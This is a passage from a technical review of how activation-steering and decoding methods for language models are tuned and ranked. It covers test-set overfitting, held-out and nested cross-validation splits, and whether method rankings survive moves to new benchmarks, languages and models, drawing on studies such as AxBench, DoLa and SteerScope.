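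In the unfair comparison, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival, compared with only 2 in the fair one. Both of those swapped places with a neighbour in the ranking, so τ was 0.929 on MRPC and CoLA and 1 on the other three datasets. Neither swap means much, because the models' scores were so close. On MRPC, MobileBERT and ELECTRA-small differed by 0.30 points before test tuning, while each varied by more than a point from run to run. If the runs are independent and the scores roughly normally distributed, the better model would score higher about 56% of the time. The two models that swapped on CoLA were only 0.14 points apart.

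Inflation varied between models. On RTE, DistilBERT gained 2.81 points from test tuning and RoBERTa gained 1.26. RoBERTa stayed ahead because it started 14.6 points ahead. If it had led by one point, the same gains would have put DistilBERT in front. So the rankings survived partly because most of the models were far enough apart. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this about CIFAR-10, where even the unfair comparison moved only one model, so the stable ranking there is weak evidence about the effect of test tuning.

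The count of 2 also relies on averaging over 30 runs. Within a single run, tuning every model on the test data reversed between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the dataset. But repeating the experiment without any test tuning changed the order even more. Two runs, both tuned on validation data, disagreed on an average of 2.5 pairs for CIFAR-10 (τ of about 0.82) and 7.2 for MRPC (τ of about 0.49).

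These figures provide a baseline that most comparisons lack. If eight methods are as close together as the models on MRPC, and each ranking comes from one run, a τ of 0.5 on a new benchmark is no evidence that the ranking has failed, because repeating the original experiment would give about the same value. If the methods are as far apart as the models on CIFAR-10, where the baseline is about 0.82, the same τ would be much stronger evidence of change. An experimenter can estimate the baseline by repeating the tuning on different random splits of the original benchmark and computing τ between the resulting rankings.

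### New test sets and public leaderboards

The findings of Fregonara and colleagues fit with earlier work on image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether a decade of tuning on the same test images had produced progress only on those images. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could, with images from the same sources and the same instructions for annotators.

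Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed. The later, more accurate models lost the least, so a one-point lead on the old test grew to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, these later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

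The top of the ImageNet ranking shows why it helps to report regret as well as the winner. On the new images, the original top model fell to third and the model originally ranked fourth took first place. Both scored 72.2%, so anyone who kept the old winner would have lost almost no accuracy.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled images. The versions differed only in how often annotators had to match an image to its label for it to be included. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one version and 2.1 points higher for another. They could not rule out that reusing the old test had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, but this would not affect the ranking.

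Fregonara and colleagues later checked their results on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of CIFAR-10 images. Models tuned on the validation data averaged 86.16% on these images and models tuned on the test data averaged 86.12%, so the small advantage from test tuning had disappeared, as expected with item overfitting. This is a weak test, because the advantage was only about 0.12 points to begin with. Choosing settings directly on CIFAR-10.1 gave 86.55%, so tuning on the images used for scoring again helped, this time by about 0.4 points. In another harmless swap, ResNet-9 fell from second on CIFAR-10 to third on CIFAR-10.1, and MobileNetV2 rose from third to second. The gap between them on CIFAR-10.1 was 0.16 points, or about three images out of 2,000.

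Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. During a competition, participants can repeatedly test their models on one set of held-out data, and their scores determine a public ranking. The final ranking uses separate data that the organisers score only once. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

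A more recent audit of 22 public leaderboards for predicting drug properties, such as absorption and toxicity, was less reassuring. Anyone can download the leaderboards' test data. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) built two versions of their own models, an honest one tuned by cross-validation on the training data and a deliberately overfitted one tuned on the test data. The honest version reached the top three on 2 leaderboards and the overfitted version on 10. On one leaderboard, for how quickly liver enzymes clear a drug, tuning on the test data moved the model from 14th to 1st.

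Koleiev and colleagues also found the problem in two real entries by the same developer. A faulty function call had mixed some test molecules into the data used for choosing settings. When they corrected it, one entry fell from 1st to 3rd on its leaderboard and the other from 2nd to 8th.

These results are compatible with the stable rankings in the other studies. Koleiev and colleagues gave one competitor an advantage and left the rest of the leaderboard alone, much like the unfair comparison in which 18 of 40 models overtook a rival. They also used the test data to select the model's molecular features, which gave the search more room to fit that data than tuning a learning rate and a few other settings would. The entries were also often close together, and a separate analysis they cite found that many of the small gaps between top entries were not statistically distinguishable. A small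 inflation in score may therefore have been enough to climb several places.

### How far the reassuring result carries over to interventions

The finding that only 2 of 40 models overtook a rival comes from an experiment in which every architecture had 30 tries and all the architectures on a dataset shared the same search ranges. Most comparisons of interventions are less evenly matched. If one steering method gets 110 tries and another gets five, the comparison falls somewhere between the fair and unfair conditions. If the baseline runs at its published settings while the new method is tuned on the test questions, the comparison matches the unfair condition.

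The number of questions matters too. Fregonara and colleagues' smallest test set had about 509 examples, whereas each of ITI's validation splits had about 40 questions. By the inflation formula, the gains on RTE would have been about 3.6 times as large on 40 questions, or 4.5 to 10 points, other things being equal. A difference of that size between two models could easily overturn a ranking.

Fregonara and colleagues also chose their 30 settings at random in advance. Sweeps over a fixed grid of layers and strengths likewise use settings chosen in advance. But many experimenters look at the first results, narrow the range and try again, or change the prompt and rerun everything. Fregonara and colleagues warn that such manual tuning, like automated searches that learn from earlier tries, could produce more inflation than they measured.

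They studied trained classifiers rather than interventions, and it is harder to say what difference that makes. Deshpande and colleagues found that steering often works well only in a narrow range of strengths. This could reduce inflation, because few settings are good enough to win by luck. But the scores of steered models often depend on sampled text and an AI judge, which add noise that a classifier's accuracy does not have. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with interventions, so the net effect is unknown.

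The experiment's most serious limitation is that its validation and test examples were random halves of the same leftover data. A setting that suits a peculiarity of the dataset gains equally on both halves, so the experiment could measure item overfitting but not benchmark overfitting. The same is largely true of CIFAR-10.1 and the Kaggle competitions, where the researchers or organisers wanted the second test to resemble the first.

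The best settings can be much less stable when the data come from a different source. Mahadik and colleagues repeated their nine DPO settings with a different collection of preference pairs and the same benchmarks. For the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on each collection was the worst of the nine on the other, a normalised regret of 1. A comparison that reuses settings from one dataset on another can therefore underrate a method because its settings don't suit the new data. The study covered only DPO, so it does not show that a ranking of methods would change as much.

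## Held-out questions from the same benchmark

The easiest way to check for item overfitting is to repeat the ranking on questions from the same benchmark that were not used to build or tune any of the methods.

### Splitting the questions three ways

The experimenter divides the benchmark at random into three parts and takes every method through the same steps:

1. Build the intervention on the first part, for example by computing the steering vector or training the probes.
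2. Run every setting on the second part, the tuning set, and pick the best.
3. Freeze everything, including the vector, layer, strength, prompt wording and scoring rule.
4. Run the frozen method once on the third part and report that score.

Building and tuning need separate parts because a vector usually fits the examples it came from better than new ones. The third part is needed because the winning setting was chosen for its high tuning score, so that score is partly luck. In the earlier example of 110 equally good settings and 400 questions, the score should fall by about 2.8 points between steps 2 and 4. If the experimenter dislikes the final score, changes something and runs step 4 again, the third part has become a second tuning set.

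Published plots of tuning scores are easy to misread for the same reason. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) plots validation accuracy against steering strength, using the best of 18 layers at each strength, so every point on the curve is already the result of selection.

### Cross-validation for small benchmarks

Splitting a small benchmark makes the final test score less precise. If an experimenter keeps 200 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions for the final test, the score of a method that is 60% accurate has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 1.7 points on all 817. Cross-validation uses every question for testing. In k-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the questions into k equal groups, called folds, builds the intervention on all but one fold and scores it on the one left out. They repeat this for every fold and average the k scores.

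This doesn't remove the luck of the search if the same average both picks the setting and serves as the result. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how misleading that can be. They generated datasets of 40 samples, each with 6,000 random numbers standing in for gene activity, and split the samples into two classes with no real difference between them, so no classifier could beat a 50% error rate on average. They then used cross-validation to tune support vector machines, a common type of classifier. The best setting had an estimated error below 30% on 38% of the datasets, but the tuned classifiers did no better than chance on fresh data.

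Nested cross-validation fixes this by repeating the whole search inside each round. With five folds, the experimenter sets one aside and runs the search on the other four, using an inner cross-validation. They then rebuild the intervention on all four with the best-scoring setting and score it on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for each fold and average the scores. In Varma and Simon's simulations, this gave estimates very close to the error on independent data.

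The five searches may pick five different settings, so the average score describes the whole procedure of tuning and then steering, not a single setting. Anyone who wants to use the method has to run one more search on all the questions. Nested cross-validation also takes more compute. A sweep of 110 settings on TruthfulQA requires about 360,000 steered answers, compared with about 90,000 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation, because each question takes part in four searches. The scores are also noisier. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites experiments in which nested cross-validation removed the inflation but increased the variance. The inflation was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, and many steering datasets are that size.

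The extra computation for nested cross-validation may not be worthwhile for someone who only wants a good method. Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared 12 types of classifier on 115 datasets in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. Ordinary and nested cross-validation chose the same classifier 62% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance. When they chose differently, the two classifiers were usually about equally accurate on new data.

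The full ranking was less stable. Averaged over the datasets, gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) fell from first under ordinary cross-validation to third under nested cross-validation, while random forests rose from third to first. Gradient boosting had one more setting to tune than its two closest rivals, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that this inflated its score. They call the two orders very different, although Kendall's τ is about 0.88, which means they are quite similar. Ignoring ties, only four of the 66 pairs are reversed, but three of those are among the top three methods, where readers look first. Wainer and Cawley say their advice doesn't apply to scientists who want to show that one method is better than another, which is what most papers that rank interventions are trying to do.

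There is a little evidence from language models. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studied classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether an answer is correct, and checked their scores with nested cross-validation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ordinary score was 0.005 higher than the nested one for one model and 0.026 lower for another. Both differences are within the variation between folds. This is only mildly reassuring, because the ordinary version used one fixed setting instead of the best-scoring one, so its scores had little inflation from selection for nested cross-validation to remove.

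### How test questions leak into the tuning

Held-out questions give a fair test only of choices made without them. If someone uses the whole benchmark to find the best layer and then splits the questions to choose a strength, the test questions have already influenced the choice of layer. Varma and Simon describe the same mistake in genetics, where researchers picked the most informative genes using all their samples and cross-validated only the later steps. This can give error estimates close to zero even when the data contain no real pattern.

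Luck can inflate a score much less when choosing among 22 layers than when choosing among thousands of genes. The inflation formula gives at most about 2 points for 22 layers, with 400 questions and ρ at 0.8. The inflation could be larger for a method like ITI, which picks 48 attention heads out of about a thousand, if test questions helped to rank the heads.

Choosing a prompt template by its test score can leak information in the same way, though few people would think to count templates as part of the search budget. An experimenter who tries five templates and keeps the one with the best test score has run a search with T = 5, which can raise the score by up to 1.3 points under the same assumptions. If they do this only for their own method, its lead grows by the same amount.

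Near-duplicate questions are harder to spot. The 5,918 question-and-answer pairs that Li and colleagues took from TruthfulQA come from only 817 questions, about seven pairs for each. Shuffling the pairs before splitting them would put the same question into all three parts. Splitting by question avoids this by keeping each question's pairs together. The outer folds in *The Confidence Manifold* likewise keep groups of related examples together.

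A random split can still put similar questions with different wording in both the tuning and test sets. For example, the prompts that Hundia and colleagues used for short-sighted choices include an offer of one dollar now or two next week, and another of one chocolate cake today or two in two days. If one is used for tuning and the other for testing, the test measures little more than whether the model makes the same choice about cake as about money.

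### AxBench: five instructions to tune, five to score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used held-out instructions in *AXBENCH* to compare about a dozen ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as rental services, into its answers. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. For every concept, they drew ten instructions from a public collection and ran each steering method at 14 strengths. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, for relevance and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to calculate the score.

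| Method | How it works | Average score | Strengths tried per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds written instructions about the concept | 0.894 | none |
| LoReFT | trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | none |
| LoRA | trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | none |
| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction for detecting and steering | 0.543 | 14 |
| Difference in means | adds a mean-difference vector | 0.239 | 14 |
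| Sparse autoencoder | adds a feature found without labelled examples | 0.165 | 14 |
| Linear probe | adds the direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 | 14 |

The held-out half matters here because the search budgets were so unequal and the tuning set had only five answers. If the scores of single answers had a standard deviation of 0.5 and ρ were 0.8, the best of 14 strengths could gain up to 0.17 from luck. Adding that to ReFT-r1's score would have put it above LoRA. But Wu and colleagues scored the methods on the other five instructions, so luck in choosing the strength can't explain the order in the table.

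But the small tuning set can still put only the steering methods at a disadvantage, because a search based on five answers will often miss the best strength. The table therefore compares the methods as tuned on five instructions, and some of them might do better with more. More instructions alone would probably not close the more than threefold gap between difference in means and prompting.

Wu and colleagues chose other settings, such as learning rates, on ten concepts that overlap with the 500 used for scoring. Such a small overlap can hardly affect the average score. A bigger concern is that they chose these settings by detection performance for methods that can also detect a concept, including ReFT-r1 and the linear probe. For LoReFT and LoRA, which can only steer, they used the steering score. Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering, as the linear probe was almost the best detector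 but one of the worst at steering. Testing on fresh instructions doesn't correct this, because the settings were already fixed. Wu and colleagues also used a single constant steering strength when choosing these settings, and acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate steering.

### Choosing the layer from training data alone

For each of five behaviours, Hundia and colleagues used 300 questions to build the vector, 50 for tuning and 50 for testing. They tested whether the 300 vector-building questions alone could narrow down the choice of layers, which would make most of the 110 runs in their full sweep unnecessary.

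Their tool is the discriminability index d′, which measures how cleanly the two kinds of response separate along the steering vector. At each layer, they place every training activation a on the line through the two group means:

κ = 2 (a − μ)·v ÷ ‖v‖²

Here v is the mean-difference vector and μ the midpoint between the two means. The scaling puts the mean of the responses with the behaviour at κ = 1 and the mean of those without it at κ = −1. The index is the distance between the means divided by the typical spread around them:

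d′ = |mean κ⁺ − mean κ⁻| ÷ √(½(var κ⁺ + var κ⁻))

On the training data the distance is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Computing the index takes no extra runs of the model, because the experimenter already recorded these activations to build the vector.

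Hundia and colleagues compared the full sweep with two smaller searches. One tried five strengths at the layer with the highest d′, and the other did the same at the three layers with the highest d′. All three searches used the tuning questions to choose among the settings they tried. Across 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the one-layer search recovered a median of 83% of the full sweep's improvement over the unsteered model, and the three-layer search recovered 97%.

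The results behind these medians vary widely. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model chose the answer that shows the behaviour. "Hallucination" here means going along with a false premise, and "corrigibility" means accepting changes made by humans.

| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | One layer (5 runs) | Three layers (15 runs) | Full sweep (110 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
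| Gemma, short-sighted choices | 24 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen, corrigibility | 32 | 78 | 84 | 90 |
| Gemma, hallucination | 32 | 72 | 76 | 96 |
| Llama, hallucination | 36 | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| Llama, flattery | 86 | 82 | 82 | 88 |

With 50 test questions, each one counts for 2 percentage points. The worst-looking result is Llama's fall from 86% to 82% on flattery, a net loss of two questions. If those were the only two answers that changed, chance alone would make both change in the same direction half the time. The recovery formula turns this loss into −200% because the full sweep gained only one question. So we can't tell from this test whether steering Llama on flattery helped, harmed or did nothing. The shortfalls on hallucination are harder to dismiss. With three layers instead of all 22, Gemma scored ten questions lower and Llama seven. Hundia and colleagues respond to the concern about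 small splits by saying that their conclusion rests on medians over 15 combinations. That is fair for the general claim but doesn't help someone who needs a layer for one behaviour.

A smaller search should also overfit less. For a method that is 60% accurate, the inflation formula with 50 tuning questions and ρ at 0.8 gives these upper limits on the luck in the winning tuning score:

- 3.6 points for 5 runs
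- 5.4 points for 15 runs
- 7.9 points for 110 runs

The reduction is real only because d′ does not depend on the tuning questions, so a layer that would have scored well on those 50 questions by luck is no more likely to be shortlisted. If the experimenter had instead shortlisted three layers by their tuning scores, the result would still reflect chance differences among the scores of all 22 layers.

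Although luck inflated its tuning scores more, the full sweep matched or beat the three-layer search on the test questions in all 15 combinations, and was strictly better in eight. If both searches had found equally good layers, the three-layer search should have won some of those eight by chance. So the full sweep probably found better layers. The main benefits of d′ here are 86% fewer runs and a less inflated tuning score.

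### Tuning on a hundred examples

Another way to save effort is to keep the search wide but use fewer questions. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) present AUSteer in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. The method changes at most 100 individual numbers in the model's activations instead of shifting whole vectors. For each task, they swept its two settings, the number of activations to change and the strength, from 1 to 100. They also tried choosing the settings on only 100 validation examples.

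On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the full sweep averaged 61.34% accuracy over five reasoning and maths tasks, and the small search averaged 61.03%. The strongest competing method, a steering method called SADI, averaged 59.49%, and the unsteered model averaged 56.01%.

It is unclear which questions the full sweep used, because the paper lists the number of example pairs and test questions for each task but no validation set. If the sweep used the test questions, the 61.34% score includes some luck. The small search scored 0.31 points lower, which gives a rough idea of how much, as long as its 100 examples were separate from the test. Part of that gap may be a real benefit of tuning on more data. AUSteer's lead over SADI is about five times as large as the gap. Feng and colleagues also ran full sweeps for the baselines, although they copied some of SADI's scores from an earlier paper, so AUSteer was probably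 at a slight disadvantage when it won with the small search.

The small search probably worked because settings near the best one do almost as well, so a noisy choice loses little accuracy. On one of the tasks, accuracy varied by only about 1.5% across strengths from 20 to 50 and between 64 and 100 changed activations. A noisy choice could lose much more with a method that works only in a narrow range, as Deshpande and colleagues found for their steering pipeline.

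Neither search covered the choice between AUSteer's two versions, one for attention heads and one for feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer. The 61.34% comes from the feed-forward version, while the attention version averaged 59.64%, barely ahead of SADI. On Qwen3-8B, the attention version did better, by 83.21% to 81.50%. Both versions beat SADI's average on all three of the main models, so AUSteer ranks above SADI whichever one we pick. But taking the better version for each model means choosing it by its test score, which makes AUSteer's lead look larger.

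### What tuning and test questions share

Held-out questions can't expose benchmark overfitting, because they share the benchmark's features with the tuning questions.

Hundia and colleagues removed one such feature by making the answer that shows the behaviour equally often A and B in their multiple-choice data, so a vector that merely made the model prefer A would not score any better. If that answer had always been A, the vector would have scored very well on both the tuning and the held-out questions. Other features remain, such as the word "Answer" and an opening bracket at the end of every test prompt. Hundia and colleagues add the vector at that bracket, so their held-out scores can't show whether the chosen layer and strength suit a question that ends differently.

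Held-out questions also share the benchmark's scoring rule. In a separate experiment with free-text answers, Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma towards accepting changes to itself. At a strength of 10, the model repeated the same question over and over, but the judge still gave the answer +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers excluded any setting that often produced broken text. Without that filter, a search could have chosen such a strength, and testing on held-out prompts with the same judge would have confirmed the choice.

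Held-out questions also cannot show that the search range was too narrow. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods on safety-related behaviours, the searches most often chose the largest and smallest strengths available, 3.0 and 1.0. Some of the best strengths may therefore lie outside that range, and a method limited by the range would look equally weak on the tuning questions and the held-out ones.

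## Other benchmarks, languages and models

To test whether a ranking depends on features of the benchmark, an experimenter has to change something that the tuning and held-out questions share. They can switch to a different benchmark, translate the requests into another language, or apply the methods to another model. In each case, they must also decide whether to keep the tuned settings.

### Frozen settings and retuned settings

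Transfer without retuning means running the methods on the new test with the settings chosen on the original benchmark, which shows whether those settings still work. If the experimenter instead repeats the search for settings on the new test, using separate questions for tuning and scoring, the result shows whether the methods still work after retuning.

A ranking can reverse on a new benchmark when settings are frozen, yet hold after retuning. Suppose method A beats method B by 70% to 65% on the original benchmark. On a new benchmark, A scores 58% and B 62% with their settings frozen, but A scores 66% and B 63% after retuning. A's old settings didn't suit the new benchmark, but A is still the better choice for anyone who can tune it.

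Tests on new benchmarks and languages can keep the intervention and its settings frozen, while tests on new models usually involve rebuilding the intervention and often retuning it. Someone who releases a single steered model needs the results with frozen settings, because they can't retune it for every kind of question users ask. Applying a method to a new model means redoing at least some of the work, because a steering vector built from one model's activations generally has no meaning in another's.

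### Inference-Time Intervention on other question sets

Li and colleagues ran an early test of transfer without retuning. They kept the attention heads, directions and strength that they had found for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA and applied them to three other datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy without ITI | Accuracy with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 real Google searches | 46.6% | 51.3% |
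| TriviaQA | 95,000 questions from trivia enthusiasts | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 35.7% | 40.2% |

Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply only a true answer, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write a plausible false one for each question. They scored the model as correct if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

These gains are smaller than the 13-point rise in the truthful-and-informative score on TruthfulQA, which is scored on written answers. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version is closer to how Li and colleagues scored the other datasets, and on it ITI raised accuracy from 25.7% to only 25.9% in one experiment and 28.8% in another. By that measure, ITI did about as well on the new datasets as on the benchmark it was tuned on. The gains on the new datasets are also some evidence against the worry that ITI merely makes the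 model answer "no" more often, since that would hardly help with trivia questions whose answers are names and dates.

Li and colleagues compared ITI only with the unmodified model, so their test cannot show whether ITI would keep its rank among other methods. In the later comparison by Cheng and colleagues, ITI led CAA by sixteen points on TruthfulQA, but that lead did not carry over to six other datasets.

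### DoLa on ten models

DoLa, the decoding method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in *DoLa* (2023), worked well on the models they tried, which all came from the Llama 1 family. A model normally predicts the next token from its last layer, but anyone can apply the same final calculation to an earlier layer's activations and get a provisional prediction. Chuang and colleagues assumed that factual knowledge has more influence in the later layers. If so, a token whose probability rises steeply between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be correct. For every token it generates, DoLa has four steps:

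1. Calculate the next-token probabilities at the last layer and at a set of candidate earlier layers.
2. Pick the candidate layer whose probabilities differ most from those at the last layer.
3. Discard any token whose probability at the last layer is below a certain fraction of the top token's. This fraction is the cut-off.
4. Score each remaining token by log(probability at the last layer ÷ probability at the earlier layer), then convert the scores to probabilities.

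Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and the last layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.40 and Canberra 0.30. If the earlier layer gives them 0.35 and 0.05, Sydney's probability grows by a factor of 1.1 and Canberra's by a factor of 6, so DoLa scores Canberra higher.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers with the cut-off at 0.1, then six cut-offs (including 0.1) with the best range, for a total of nine different settings. They chose the best setting by its accuracy on the same TruthfulQA questions they used for the final comparison. By the inflation formula, this could add up to about one point to DoLa's accuracy if ρ is 0.8. The unmodified model gets no such gain because it had no settings to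 choose.

Even with this advantage, DoLa substantially improved only two of the ten models. The table gives MC2, the share of probability assigned to the true answers, for the seven models whose scores are consistent throughout the paper. The last two columns concern a scoring error in the original work.

| Model | Unmodified | DoLa | DoLa with the original scoring | Unmodified, with a constant added |
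|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

For the other three models, the paper gives two sets of baseline scores, but DoLa gains less than two points on either set.

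The error arose because most answers are several tokens long. A correct scorer adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise an answer's total. Chuang and colleagues added up the raw scores from step 4 without converting them to probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues found that these scores were all positive, so every extra token raised the total, which favored long answers. On some TruthfulQA questions the true answer is the longest, and the model got credit for choosing it. Chuang and colleagues had reported that Llama 1's MC2 rose from 41% to 64%. With correct scoring, it rose to 52%, about half the reported gain.

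To confirm the explanation, Da Silva and colleagues left DoLa out. They shifted the unmodified model's raw scores so that they were all positive, then added 20 to each. As the last column shows, this alone raised Llama 2's MC2 from 43.4% to 61.8%. With the original scoring, DoLa would therefore have appeared to work on most of these models. Held-out questions from TruthfulQA would not have exposed the mistake, because their true answers also tend to be long.

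On FACTOR, a benchmark that asks the model to pick the correct continuation of a news passage, the original scoring had not exaggerated DoLa's gain on Llama 1. The model's score rose from 58% to 62% by the original figures and to 63% by the corrected ones. Pythia, the other model that had gained on TruthfulQA, fell from 51% to 48%. The remaining eight models changed by at most one point. Llama 1 is therefore the only model that DoLa clearly improved on both benchmarks, and it is also the one on which Chuang and colleagues had developed the method.

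Da Silva and colleagues tried to find out why Llama 1 is different by tracking the probabilities of true and false answers from layer to layer. In most of the models, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so the earlier layers contained little information that could separate them. They suspected that this pattern came from a second stage of training that many newer models go through, but OLMo already showed it early in its first stage. They tested no other explanation directly, so the reason remains unclear.

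### Function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues also tested two steering methods that are meant to replace worked examples with a vector that has the same effect. For example, a model given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" will usually continue with "slow". With the vector, the model should be able to do the same without the first two pairs.

To make a task vector, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt with five examples and records its activations at one layer. When the model gets a new word without examples, they replace its activations at that layer with the recorded ones. To make a function vector, the experimenter averages each attention head's output over many prompts with ten examples, then adds up the averages for selected heads. They add this vector to the model's activations at one layer. To select the heads, they give the model mismatched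 examples and measure how much each head's average output helps restore the right answer.

The tests covered up to 36 models and 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. Da Silva and colleagues compared each steered model with the same model given five examples in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of all model and task combinations in which steering reached a given share of the accuracy achieved with five examples.

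| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination. The default function vectors also use the better of two head counts, with the strength fixed at 1. The full search tries eight head counts and eight strengths at every layer.

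Retuning helped a great deal, so the default settings were to blame for many of the earlier failures. But even after the full search, function vectors fell short of the 90% mark in almost half of the combinations, which suggests that the method itself often doesn't transfer.

The order of the two methods also depends on the search. Task vectors beat function vectors in every column at the default settings but lose in every column after the full search. The task vector tests left out two families of models, so the comparison isn't quite even. Chance also inflates the full search's results, because da Silva and colleagues tested each function vector on 50 word pairs and reported the best result on those same pairs. For a method that is 50% accurate, picking the best of 64 equally good settings could raise the measured accuracy by up to about 7 points if ρ is 0.8, enough to lift some combinations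 over a threshold. They considered 50 pairs sufficient because they were looking only for large differences. That is reasonable for the conclusion that function vectors often fail, since the inflation could only have hidden failures, but function vectors' lead over task vectors is less certain.

The best number of heads varied too much between models for one default to suit them all. On the task of naming capitals, GPT-J, a model from the original research, came close to its best accuracy with only 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B showed no benefit until the function vector included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of its heads. Using GPT-J's setting on Mistral would have made function vectors seem unable to do this task.

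### SteerScope: the same strength in five languages

The tests of DoLa and function vectors show how individual methods perform on new models, but a ranking requires testing many methods under the same conditions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, using a suite of tests called SteerScope. SteerScope has the same task as AXBENCH, the same three ratings (for the concept, relevance and fluency) and the same overall score that combines them.

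For each method with an adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest overall score on English prompts. They kept that strength fixed and tested every method on the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the concept gain, the rise in the concept rating over the unsteered model in the same language. It covers the 2-billion-parameter model and the 13 methods that raised its overall score by at least 0.1 in English.

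| Method | How it works | Gain in English | Average gain in the other four | Rank, English → others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | trained direction at every layer, with a strength that varies by token | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1 → 1 |
| LoReFT | trained edit to the activations | 1.21 | 1.09 | 2 → 3 |
| SFT | retrains the model on examples of the concept | 1.17 | 0.88 | 3 → 6 |
| LoRA | trained addition to the weights | 1.08 | 1.12 | 4 → 2 |
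| FLAS | network that shifts the activations in several steps | 1.06 | 0.47 | 5 → 12 |
| Prompt Steering | instructions that a language model writes for each concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 6 → 4 |
| RePS | vector trained on preferred and rejected responses | 0.92 | 0.89 | 7 → 5 |
| HyperSteer | network that produces a vector from a description of the concept | 0.79 | 0.80 | 8 → 8 |
| S-PSR | like A-PSR, but at one layer | 0.78 | 0.66 | 9 → 11 |
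| Simple Prompt Steering | one fixed instruction with the concept filled in | 0.77 | 0.87 | 10 → 7 |
| SSV | vector trained on example responses | 0.71 | 0.68 | 11 → 9 |
| ReFT-r1 | trained direction for detecting and steering | 0.68 | 0.67 | 12 → 10 |
| DiffMean | mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 13 → 13 |

Changing the language reverses 15 of the 78 pairs, so Kendall's τ, the measure based on reversed pairs, is about 0.62. A-PSR stays first, so choosing it from the English results would lead to no regret. FLAS falls from 5th to 12th and accounts for seven of the 15 reversals. SFT also drops, but its result is less reliable because Yang and colleagues scored it on 13 concepts and the other methods on 50. Leaving SFT out hardly changes the agreement (12 of 66 pairs reversed, τ of 0.64). S-PSR, SSV and ReFT-r1 are within 0.02 of each other in the new languages, so their order could easily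 be due to noise.

Yang and colleagues didn't retune any method in the new languages, so FLAS may have fallen because the strength chosen for English didn't suit them, or because the method itself works less well outside English. On the 9-billion-parameter model, its gain fell only from 1.15 to 1.01, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the language.

Concept gain also does not measure some of the damage steering causes. HyperSteer kept its 8th place and its full concept gain, but its loss in relevance roughly doubled and its loss in fluency nearly tripled. It retained only 57% of its improvement in the overall score, compared with 92% for A-PSR and 100% for Prompt Steering. For 11 of the 13 methods, steering harmed relevance more in the other languages than in English.

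### A new language compared with a new model

The full results of Yang and colleagues make it possible to compare a change of language with a change of model, using the same 13 methods each time:

| Change | Reversed pairs, concept gain | τ | Reversed pairs, overall score | τ |
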